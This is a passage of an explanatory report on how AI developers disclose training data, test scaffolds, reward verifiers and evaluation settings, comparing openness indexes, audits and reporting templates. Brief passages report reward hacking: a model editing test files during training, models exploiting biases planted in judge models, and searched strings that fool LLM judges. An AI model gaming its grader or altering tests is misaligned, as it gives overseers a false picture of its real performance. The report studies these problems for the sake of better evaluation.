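| Overlap with benchmark graders | The coding benchmark also uses HeronTest, but with different tests; the mathematics benchmark uses another matcher | Inferred from Gupta and Joshi's separate entry for the grader |
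| Reward for reasoning text | None for its content; any response over 32,000 tokens earns 0 | Inferred |
| Known reward hacking | The model edited test files in early runs; Heron Labs then made them read-only | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Training runs | One full run; three runs of a 3-billion-parameter version gained 4, 5 and 7 points | Gupta and Joshi; smaller version inferred |
| Random-reward control | The smaller version gained 1 point | Gupta and Joshi |
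| Before and after | Same settings and attempts; unanswered factual questions fell from 200 to 150 of 500; calibration error fell from 0.21 to 0.18 | Tu and colleagues |

The error rates let a reader correct the training reward. If a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, then:

average reward = false positive rate + J × true success rate

Suppose the average reward for code rose from 52.0% to 64.8%. J was 1 − 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.92 at the start and 1 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.83 at the end, so the true success rates were:

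start: (0.520 − 0.06) ÷ 0.92 = 50%

end: (0.648 − 0.15) ÷ 0.83 = 60%

The reward therefore rose by 12.8 points, but true success rose by only 10. If Heron Labs had published only the starting error rates, the same calculation would have put the final success rate at 64%. In the audit sample, 30 of 200 wrong programs passed, so the 95% interval for the final false positive rate is about 10% to 20%, and the final success rate could be from 57% to 62%.

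Part of any gain in mathematics probably came from formatting, because the matcher rejected far fewer correct answers by the end. On factual questions, declining to answer earns a reward of 0.3, so guessing has a higher expected reward whenever the model has more than a 30% chance of being right.

The entry on reasoning text matters because a model can learn to write reasoning that a grader scores highly. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained on step-by-step scores lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses. Even Heron's length limit affects the reasoning, since a solution that runs too long gets no reward even if it was heading for the right answer.

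### Secrecy, mixed rewards and gaming

Much of Heron's table would be of little use to a competitor. The error rates, number of runs and before-and-after results are measurements, and Tu and colleagues deliberately avoid prescribing a training recipe. The problem sources and each domain's share are more sensitive, because good problems are expensive to collect. A developer could describe these in broad categories and still publish everything else. Gupta and Joshi's request for the verifier's verdicts and code goes further, and a company that has spent heavily on its own graders may have good reason to refuse.

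Mixed rewards are hard to summarise in one number. Heron's final false positive rates average 14% when weighted by each domain's share of training, but the judge's rate is 31%. A row for every domain would be impractical for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose reinforcement learning covered hundreds of domains. Its developer could instead group the domains by type of verifier and give the range of error rates in each group. Rewards may also change during training. Zhang describes a method that first rewards correct formatting and later shifts to accuracy. The kind of changelog Gilbert and colleagues proposed could record such changes, along with the weight of each reward term.

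Publishing a grader makes little difference to a model in training, which can find flaws by trial and error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judge models. The models in training exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

People who exploit a disclosed grader are a more serious concern. Researchers used judges' output probabilities to find short strings that pushed false positive rates above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That figure is an upper bound, and more realistic strings had less effect, but someone who knows which judge a developer uses can run the same kind of search. A rival could also train a model to suit a published benchmark grader. Developers can reduce both risks by keeping some tests and a second grader private while still publishing the verifier's version and error rates.

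Openness also helps people find and repair faults. One automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another set of agent tasks, stronger graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks solved.

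## How much do open releases reveal about how the model was built?

A proposal for reporting training data, scaffolds or rewards helps readers only if developers follow it. Some researchers have measured what developers disclose by grading how open a release is, while others have checked its documents against a list of questions. Neither method is mainly for interpreting benchmark scores, so a release can earn a good grade and still omit information readers need to understand its scores.

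### Three schemes for grading openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 in 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers must release "sufficiently detailed information" about their training data, but not all the data itself. They must list the training data that is public or obtainable from third parties, and state where to get it. They need only describe data that nobody else can obtain, such as private medical records.

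Some critics of this rule argue that training data is like source code, because the weights encode statistical patterns from it. Defenders answer that privacy, licences and a lack of consent can make full release of the data impossible.

A description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself when interpreting a benchmark score. If Olmo 3's developers had called their reinforcement learning data unshareable and only described it, the release might still have met the OSI's rule, but the ZebraLogic leak could have stayed hidden.

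The Model Openness Framework has three classes. Class III, "Open Model", covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and Class I adds the training data. DeepSeek's R1 model was in Class III in January 2025, since the company had released the weights and described its training methods but had not released the training data. The framework may soon matter more, because *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends it as the reference standard for certifying AI systems as digital public goods. No AI system has yet received that certification.

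The European Open Source AI Index grades individual features of a release, such as its weights, data, code and documentation, as open, partly open or closed.

| Scheme | Form of the grade | Training data | Scaffolds and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Pass or fail | Detailed description, plus a list of obtainable data | No separate item; training code should include the reward code |
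| Model Openness Framework | Class III, II or I | Required only for Class I | No separate item; Class II requires training and test code |
| European Open Source AI Index | A grade for each feature | Graded separately for the base model and the finished model | No separate item; training code is one of the features |

A verifier is part of the training code and a benchmark scaffold is part of the test code, so the first two schemes, read strictly, would cover both. But a developer could publish the code without reporting how often the verifier was wrong or how many steps the agent was allowed. Outsiders could work out some of this from the code, but few readers of a benchmark table will try.

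The schemes also include criteria that have no bearing on a score. A developer could disclose every detail of its data and rewards and still fail the OSI's test because its licence forbids commercial use. A company can also market a system as open to impress regulators and customers while withholding the parts that outsiders would need to examine it, a practice Smith and colleagues describe as "open-washing".

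Disclosure can also be incomplete because of the base model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build a fully open search agent, does not count DR Tulu as fully open. DR Tulu's developers published their pipeline for training the agent, but they started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data is not fully available. This strict rule makes sense for interpreting benchmark scores, because a model built on Qwen2.5 could reproduce the MATH-500 questions that Qwen2.5 appears to have memorised, even if every later training example were public.

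### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each for one flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

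The mean score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding). The indicators changed for the first time and some became stricter, so the drop does not mean that the average company became 18 points more secretive. Stanford University (2025) gave the same caution when it announced the figures.

The set of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, lists four newcomers with low scores: DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been:

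(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the fall. Several companies from the 2024 edition were also missing from the 2025 edition, so even 49 and 58 are not fully comparable.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The 2024 reports had revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, which accounted for much of that year's rise in the average score from 37 to 58. A company's score on the Index therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into its report.

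However, changes in the criteria can't explain all of the decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations to train, but in 2025 it gave no such figure for its new model.

The five developers whose flagship models had open weights scored higher for transparency on average than the eight with closed models, at about 50 compared with about 35, but this was mostly due to two of them. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30, which is below the closed developers' average.

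Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that the Index assessed DeepSeek for R1, Alibaba for Qwen 3 and Meta for Llama 4. These companies' scores may not apply to their other models, including newer releases.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. They published many benchmark results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its benchmarks. Six companies, all assessed for closed models, earned no points for basic information such as model size and architecture, which open weights largely reveal.

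The Index is a poor guide to reward signals. One indicator requires the objective of every training stage, but a developer can satisfy it by stating the stage's purpose, and the guidance gives "making the model less harmful" as an example. A developer could so earn the point without naming any verifier used in its reinforcement learning. Another indicator requires code that lets outsiders train and run the model, but the published code doesn't have to match what the developer used.

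There appears to be no 2026 edition. Wan and colleagues published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, so 2026 citations refer to the 2025 scores.

### An audit of 41 releases

The October 2026 audit *What Carries Forward?* used 24 of the Index's indicators to assess individual releases instead of companies. It covered only pretraining, so it contains nothing on rewards or scaffolds. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the two authors checked each against the developers' documents. The second author saw the first's decisions, so the audit has no independent measure of how often two people would agree.

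The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.07. The lowest fully open score (14, for BLOOM) was higher than the highest open-weight score (10, for Llama 1 and the first Falcon models).

This comparison is partly circular, as the authors acknowledge. They classed a release as fully open if it gave substantial access to the training code and to either the data or the information needed to reproduce it, and two of the 24 indicators give points for the same access. All 14 fully open entries earned both points, and no open-weight entry earned either.

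Four other indicators also favour fully open projects. They ask about licensed data and data from the developer's own users, and a developer can earn the points by stating that it used none. This is easy for a project that trains only on public data. The table shows the averages without these indicators, calculated from the audit's published counts:

| Indicators included | Open-weight average | Fully open average |
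|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 5.19 | 16.07 |
| 22, without training code and data replicability | 5.19 | 14.07 |
| 18, also without licensed data and user data | 5.00 | 10.21 |

The gap shrinks from 10.9 points to 5.2, but fully open releases still meet about twice as many of the remaining 18 requirements. The circularity therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

Open-weight developers usually disclosed how much data they used but not where it came from. Of the 27 entries, 23 gave the size of the training data, five described how the developer acquired it, and only one identified the largest public datasets. None gave an adequate breakdown by type of source, such as news sites or code repositories. A reader may learn that a model was trained on trillions of tokens but not whether they included an archive of contest problems.

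### When a zero does not mean silence

The audit's strict rules can make a release look less informative than it is. No entry earned the point for third-party data access, although all 14 fully open entries included enough information for outsiders to obtain or rebuild the data. To earn the point, a developer must name at least one independent organisation that has direct access, and developers who offer their data to everyone may see no need to name one.

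The rule on overlap with benchmarks is just as demanding. A developer must report the overlap for every capability benchmark in its results and explain its method. Meta searched Llama 3.1's training data for shared 8-grams and published results for its main benchmarks, but it received no credit because it left some benchmarks out. None of the 41 entries met the criterion, but that doesn't mean that no developer published useful overlap figures.

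Similarly, none of the fully open entries met the criterion for language composition, which requires developers to report the share of every language that makes up at least 1% of the data. Someone with enough storage could calculate these shares from a public dataset, though that takes much more work than reading a table. Readers of most open-weight releases can't calculate them at all.

### Newer releases do not always disclose more

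The audit also compared each release with the next one in its family, 24 pairs in all. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Across individual indicators, later releases lost 38 points and gained 28.

This is only weak evidence of a general decline. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 17 changes would be falls about 17% of the time. Two pairs, Llama 1 to Llama 2 and Falcon to Falcon 2, account for 13 of the 38 losses. It is safer to conclude that a good report on one model does not guarantee a good one on its successor.

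The Llama family shows that a release can score higher than its predecessor and still omit details that an earlier release disclosed. NTIA noted that Meta listed Llama 1's data sources with their shares but described Llama 2's data only vaguely, and the score dropped from 10 to 6. It rose to 8 for Llama 3.1 because Meta explained how it had processed the data and described its hardware. But Meta divided the data only into broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Someone worried about contamination would have learned more from Llama 1's list.

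OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but not for all the same disclosures. OLMo 3 gained points for describing its hardware, its web crawling and the types of sources in its data. It lost points on its total training compute, the compute provider and the models it was derived from.

The last of these losses seems to contradict *Olmo 3*, which promises access to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency". The audit and the paper could both be right, because the audit gives credit for an explicit statement about a model's origins, not for files that would let an outsider work them out. A fully open release therefore still benefits from a short, clear summary of those origins.

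DeepSeek's scores fell more steadily. Its first three entries each scored 6, V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash scored 3. V3 lost the points for explaining how and why DeepSeek processed the data, V3.2 lost the point for hardware, and V4-Flash lost the point for the models it depended on. V4-Flash's remaining points were for the size of the data, the training stages and their objectives.

A developer that lost points did not necessarily start hiding anything, because the auditors counted information from an earlier report only if the later release explicitly said it still applied. A developer would lose points if it kept the same data pipeline but didn't say so. The auditors recommend that each release list which earlier descriptions still hold and which have changed. This would take little effort, and it would be especially useful when a developer credits an improvement to one change,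 as Moonshot AI did with the extra reinforcement learning in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Four recent releases compared

The next table compares how well four releases from 2026 explain their architecture, data, scaffold and rewards. Neither the Index nor the audit shows how well a release explains the last two. Apertus 1.5 and K2-Horizon are fully open, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 are open-weight.

| | Apertus 1.5 | K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4 |
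|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 or 70 billion parameters; vocabulary broken down into text, image and audio | Total and active parameters | Card lists 21 specifications, including "93" layers and "896" experts | "Million-Token Context" |
| Training data | "All used training datasets are openly available for download" | Pretraining data to download; programs to rebuild the rest | Card names no sources; separate technical report covers the data | Size disclosed; sources and processing not described well enough to earn points in the audit |
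| Test scaffold | Public "evaluation harnesses" for text and multimodal tests | Some results marked "strict = no internet access" | Card names the scaffold for most coding tests, such as "the Kimi Code harness" | One model compared with two search methods |
| Reward signal | Stage named as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"; code and stage checkpoints released | A verifier scored each of five specialist models | Card has no description; technical report covers reinforcement learning | No rating, since the audit excluded reinforcement learning |

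Someone who read only the model cards for Kimi K3 would underestimate how much Moonshot disclosed. NVIDIA's card has the same gaps as Moonshot's own, but Moonshot also published a technical report with the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) noted. According to third-party notes on Hugging Face, the report covers the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning environments and how the company created tasks for them. It also describes nine expert models, divided by subject and reasoning effort, which Moonshot used to train the final model.

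Moonshot's card is much better on scaffolds, and the details affect how to interpret its scores. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Kimi K3 scored 91.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4. Moonshot AI states in a footnote that Kimi K3's scaffold condensed the context whenever it reached 300,000 tokens. Without this, and with the full million-token context window, Kimi K3 also scored 90.4, so its narrow lead depended on a scaffold setting.

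On Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, the main models used different scaffolds. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 with Moonshot's Kimi Code, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8 with OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Fable 5 88.0 with Terminus 2. For each rival, Moonshot used the best score it could find with any scaffold. This favored the rivals, but the table therefore compares agents rather than models. Moonshot also ran Kimi K3 on its in-house coding benchmark with a competitor's scaffold, Claude Code, and it scored 73.7, slightly higher than the 72.9 it got with Kimi Code.

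The card includes details that many readers wouldn't think to ask for. On the in-house benchmark, Claude Fable 5 fell back to another model on 13 of 80 tasks and refused one. For PostTrainBench, which has agents train other models, Moonshot used H20 processors instead of the official H100s. However, the card omits the version of Kimi Code, its step limit and the cost of the coding tests, so it falls well short of fully disclosing the scaffold.

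*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two ways to give DeepSeek-V4-Pro access to a search engine. In retrieval-augmented search, software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. In agentic search, the model decides what to look up as it works. On 196 easy factual questions, agentic search won 56.1% of the comparisons, lost 21.9% and tied the rest. Because the model was the same and a gap of 110 wins to 43 is far too large to be chance, the difference must come from the search setup. A customer learns more about DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a search assistant from this comparison than from a single score with an unnamed scaffold.

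The fully open releases are better for studying training. Xu and colleagues published separate checkpoints of Apertus 1.5 after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders can run both on the same new tasks and measure how much reinforcement learning added, without relying on the developers' comparison. The project also released its preference training data, and an appendix to its report contains the judge model's rubric prompts.

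Apertus 1.5 has an optional thinking mode, which raised the smaller model's mathematics results by up to 20 points. The mode is set in the prompt format, so the published test code is most useful if the developer also records which setting produced each result.

K2-Horizon's label for tests without internet access is useful for a similar reason. The *K2-Horizon* report also gives the reasoning effort of the closed models in its comparisons, so readers can see that they did not all run at the same setting. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, K2-Horizon's largest model beat GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort and came close to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at maximum effort.

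Neither kind of release is better on every point. On the evidence in the table, a reader can use Kimi K3's card to find which scaffold produced a coding score, though information about the model's rewards takes more searching to find. Checking whether test questions leaked into a model's training data requires a fully open release.

### The cost of checking

A fully open release lets outsiders repeat the training, but few can afford to. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, estimate that reproducing the small fully open model OLMoE-1B-7B would cost about $200,000, and SmolLM3-3B $719,000. They aimed to train a model for much less, and their best one, with about 2 billion parameters, took 22,514 processor-hours on consumer graphics cards. The final run cost about $6,900. They published the data, code and weights, so a university group could realistically repeat the training.

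They also showed how such access can help explain a model's results. They trained two versions from the same starting point on the same pool of data. For one, they put the data in random order. For the other, they placed the more highly rated documents later and averaged several checkpoints to get the final weights. After identical fine-tuning, the second version did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Someone with only the two finished models might have attributed this difference to fine-tuning, when it came from pretraining.

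Most checks take much less computing power than retraining a model. Searching the reinforcement learning data for benchmark questions requires storage and ordinary processors, and comparing two checkpoints requires only enough hardware to run them. One group can publish its findings for everyone else, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3, so a fully open release can help readers who never download it.

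## Do general reporting templates close the gap?

Most readers will never search a training set or rerun a checkpoint, so they depend on written records of tests. A general reporting template is meant to make those records uniform across models, benchmarks and testers. The most ambitious one, Evaluation Cards, is also a public website whose programs fill in the template from existing records. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of scores lacked at least one basic setting. The testers may not have disclosed the settings, or the programs that gathered the results may not have copied them.

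### How Evaluation Cards traces a score

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and public database for AI test results. It illustrates the need for them with Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test, MMLU. Differences in the testing software caused the gap. Each record therefore has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and what each metric means. It can also link to a file with the model's answer to every question.

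A metric's name alone can mislead. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error ÷ number of units)

Some software counts tokens as the units, and some counts words. On the same text, with the same total error, Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Lower scores are better, so a reader who compared the word-based score with another model's token-based score of 7 would wrongly prefer the other model.

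A model's answers to individual questions can reveal faults that no list of settings would. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with the official records of HELM, a test suite from Stanford. On one benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and a low score. On another, the official run and the rerun had different questions despite using the same settings.

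Evaluation Cards adds two kinds of information to these records. One is a description of each benchmark, which a language model drafts from papers and dataset pages. The other is a few facts about each model, such as its release date and parameter count, from public catalogues. Programs then match different spellings of the same name and give every score a path with five levels:

family → composite → benchmark → split → metric

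A composite is a named collection of benchmarks, and a split is one part of a benchmark. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The claim's path runs from the MATH family through the Artificial Analysis composite to MATH-500, then to its "advanced-math" split, and finally to accuracy, so a reader can see that the score covers only part of MATH-500.

A single record may also hold several scores. One HELM record for GPT-4o contains results on five benchmarks and their average. The programs separate these scores, so GPT-4o's 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, appears beside other testers' MMLU-Pro scores. The programs keep the average out of the site's rankings.

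The site then computes four signals. These were the rules in the June 2026 paper:

| Signal | What the programs check |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum output length; for agents, also the scaffold, its plan and its limits |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results contain an entry |
| Provenance | Whether the developer, an outsider or both reported the score, and which risks the benchmark relates to |
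| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale, either between setups or between reporters |

The last signal would flag GPT-5's results on MATH-500, where three organisations' scores range from 84.7% to 98.9%. But the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a benchmark has. On a competition with 30 problems, two extra correct answers add 6.7 points, so chance alone can trigger the warning.

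### What the audit counted

The audit covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric, and 48,698 of them (96.5%) failed the reproducibility check. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. On agent benchmarks, every combination lacked the plan and the limits.

The check is lenient in some ways, because a score can pass without a prompt, a random seed or any description of the hardware, but it is too strict for some tests. Software can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, without generating any text. Temperature and output length then don't affect the score, but the June rule still required reporting both.

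Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, the developers' records included 0.0% of the two basic settings, and the outsiders' records included only 16.6%.

Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Of the remaining 900 or so, only 180 had results from both a developer and an outsider, which is about 0.4% of all pairs. In most of the 900, therefore, both reporters must have been outsiders.

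These averages include thousands of little-known models, and popular models more often have results from several organisations. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models had scores from at least two organisations. GPT-5 had results from 19 organisations across 118 benchmarks.

Reuel and colleagues measured how often scores disagree when several parties report them. Scores diverged by more than the threshold for 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but for 94 of the 181 metrics (51.9%) on which the programs could compare organisations directly. The second figure is more useful to someone who has two comparable scores, though it comes from a small and unrepresentative group.

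Some of the disagreements may be mistakes in matching names. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand and found that the programs had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and only 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two benchmarks creates false disagreements, while splitting one in two hides the fact that several parties reported it. In one of the paper's examples of a disagreement, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, and the example doesn't specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

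### Missing from the report or from the record?

Suppose Heron Labs publishes its 62% score in a table and gives the temperature in a footnote. If a program copies the model's name, the benchmark and the score into the database but not the footnote, the audit would count the temperature as missing, although Heron Labs disclosed it.

Records in Every Eval Ever can omit most settings because Batzner and colleagues made them optional, so that they could include older results with little documentation. The database draws on 31 formats, and on average 23% of the records in each format include temperature. For three widely used testing programs, including HELM, converters copy the temperature and output limit directly from the logs. Volunteers wrote separate programs for public leaderboards. Batzner and colleagues' descriptions of these programs mention scores, ranks, prices and speeds, but no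 sampling settings.

The difference between developers and outsiders may therefore reflect how each result reached the database. The settings are filled in automatically when an outsider uploads a log, but they are missing when a developer's score is copied from a table. An average of 0.0% across 180 pairs is easier to explain this way than by assuming that no developer published its settings. Some developers do publish them, such as Moonshot AI, which gave the temperature for all its Kimi K3 tests, though that release came after the audit.

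The pattern of missing settings points in the same direction. If 95.6% of scores lack the output length, 93.9% lack the temperature and 96.5% lack at least one setting, then the share that lacks both is at least:

95.6% + 93.9% − 96.5% = 93.0%

Records almost always include both settings or neither. This could be because their inclusion depends on the collection method, but testers who disclose nothing would produce the same pattern.

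The effect of the collection method is much clearer for the completeness signal. Reuel and colleagues conclude that benchmark documentation is thin from a median score of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks, but that median mostly reflects how far the project had progressed in processing them. A benchmark scores 10.7% when three of the 28 fields are filled in, and only 211 of the 635 had an automatically drafted description. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with such a description averaged 93% and the others 11%. A benchmark with a detailed paper would therefore score about 11% if the project had not yet processed the paper.

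Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not a complete census and that it probably differs from the results it leaves out. However, they also describe the missing settings as a property of the public record. A direct test would be to pick 200 flagged scores at random and read the original reports. If 60 of the reports gave both settings, the true gap would be:

96.5% × (140 ÷ 200) ≈ 68%

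Reading the documents might well reduce the figure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited papers instead of database records and found at least some inference settings in most of the agent papers. The contrast suggests that a database can miss a good deal of what documents contain, although they audited benchmark papers, not model releases.

The website's wording does not allow for this possibility. Its plain-language view turns a missing field into the statement that the prompting "is not documented". *Evaluation Cards*, the site's quick-start guide from the EvalEval Coalition (the research group behind both projects), goes further and calls every undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made". An empty field is not evidence of intent, and the accurate wording would be "not found in the collected record".

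### Why the live site shows a smaller gap

Anyone who looks up the 96.5% on the website will find a different number. By mid-November 2026, the front page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, reported that 78% of scores left something undisclosed:

| | Paper, June 2026 | Website, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores counted | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Items required | Temperature and output length, plus three more for agents | Up to eight, depending on the kind of test |
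| At least one item missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Output length missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% | 76%, where top-p or top-k also counts |
| Divergence between parties | 51.9% | 21% |

Both the collection and the rule had changed. EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items: decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, testing software, software version, context handling, the part of the benchmark used, and the number of attempts. A record passes on an item if it includes any one of several fields, so a record with top-p but no temperature now passes on decoding settings. The new rule also exempts tests scored from probabilities, which corrects the earlier overcounting.

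The new rule is stricter in other respects, since testers must now name the software, the version and the part of the benchmark used for every test. But the programs check context handling and attempts only if the record indicates that the model ran as an agent. This gives testers an incentive to leave out that fact, because they then face fewer checks.

The fall from 96.5% to 78% is not evidence that reporting improved. The published figures don't show how much of it came from the new rule and how much from new records. The number of scores that passed rose from 1,763 in June to about 29,600 in November. If the rule and the older records had not changed, about a third of the roughly 84,000 additional scores would have had to be complete to produce that rise. A few large uploads of well-documented logs could achieve that, even if developers reported no more than before.

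Other parts of the site still give older figures. EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* puts the share of scores with complete setup documentation at about 3%, which matches the June result rather than the front page's 22%. The counts for the same month also differ slightly, with 30 reporting organisations and 635 benchmarks in the paper but 31 and 632 in the quick-start guide. The guide sensibly advises readers to cite the date of the snapshot they used. They should also state how a missing setting was defined, because that rule can change too.

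### What the other templates cover

The other templates are documents for people to fill in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a template for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers the threat that the test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, the model's results, a human or other baseline, and how the developer interpreted the outcome.

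STREAM's section on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, is its most relevant to scaffolds. The report must identify the exact model version, state which safeguards were active and how the testers adapted their methods, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. Without this information, a low score could mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that the testers made little effort to bring it out, or that a safeguard blocked the answers. Distinguishing these causes is especially important for open-weight models, because McCaslin and colleagues note that the decision to release one is often irreversible.

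STREAM also requires the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under other test conditions. If a detail could help someone cause harm, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent party and publishing that party's statement. A developer could do the same for a commercially sensitive verifier.

Three other templates have a broader subject. Audit Cards (Staufer et al., 2025) record the circumstances of an evaluation, which McCaslin and colleagues describe as including the auditors' computing resources, their access to datasets and any independent review. Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed EvalCards, or "Evaluation Disclosure Cards", to make reports easier to reproduce, more accessible and more useful for governance. These are separate from Evaluation Cards, although Dhar worked on both. Eval Factsheets (Bordes et al., 2025) document evaluations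 in general, and Batzner and colleagues place them among proposals that leave out the low-level details of a test. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison, all three, like STREAM, provide part of a reporting framework but no format for the data from individual runs.

Canada's industry department (ISED) sets out five minimum disclosures in *What information should AI evaluators share?*: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings (including the temperature and the system and user prompts), the limitations, and any conflict of interest. ISED also asks for confidence intervals in almost every report.

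ISED recommends keeping a large part of each test set private to limit contamination. Because this makes the test harder for outsiders to check, ISED suggests that impartial third parties hold the private questions and run the tests.

ISED says its advice is consistent with AI 800-2, a document from the US standards agency NIST, but applies to more than automated tests. Reuel and colleagues cite AI 800-2 as an initial public draft from January 2026, meaning a version released for comment rather than a finished guideline. ISED also refers evaluators to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and warns that templates must stay flexible.

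The next table shows how far four of these proposals cover the facts that a reader needs to interpret a score:

| Template | Architecture | Training data | Scaffold | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Optional parameter count | Empty | Testing software and version; tools, limits and isolation when the logs include them | Empty |
| Evaluation Cards | Parameter count from public catalogues | Empty | Software, version, context handling and attempts | Empty |
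| STREAM | Empty, apart from the exact model version | Empty | Elicitation techniques and active safeguards | Empty |
| ISED's guidance | Empty, apart from the model version | Empty | Prompts and settings, with more detail for complex systems | Empty |

The gaps in the architecture column matter little for open-weight models, since outsiders can read most of that information from the files. The gaps in the training data and reward columns are a bigger problem, and some fields only appear to fill them. Evaluation Cards has entries for a benchmark's dataset, and Every Eval Ever has a field for the judge model that graded the test, but neither describes the tested model's training data or what it was rewarded for.

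The empty columns partly result from an effort to make the templates easy to adopt. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if at least one source already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. Reuel and colleagues also left out items that seldom appear in published documents, fearing that evaluators would abandon a form full of blanks. This is a reasonable way to build a database, but the resulting template fits current reporting habits, and developers rarely report the error rates of their verifiers.

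Contamination may be the first gap to close. Evaluation Cards currently covers it only in free text about a benchmark's limitations, but Reuel and colleagues name a structured entry for contamination as their most important next addition. Until then, a developer could link a general record to specialised documents, such as a Harness Card for the scaffold, a reward protocol, and overlap figures for the training data.

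### Who fills in a template?

One field in Evaluation Cards, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, relies entirely on volunteers. It was empty for all 635 benchmarks at the time of the audit. This is weak evidence because the website was new, but Reward Reports and the shared script for measuring train-test overlap also attracted few developers. Reuel and colleagues blame the workload, because a new form often repeats what developers have already written in a model card.

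McCaslin and colleagues call model cards the most widely adopted format for reporting on models, but developers can publish one and leave out almost anything. Even a widely used template helps readers only if it includes the entries they need and developers complete them.

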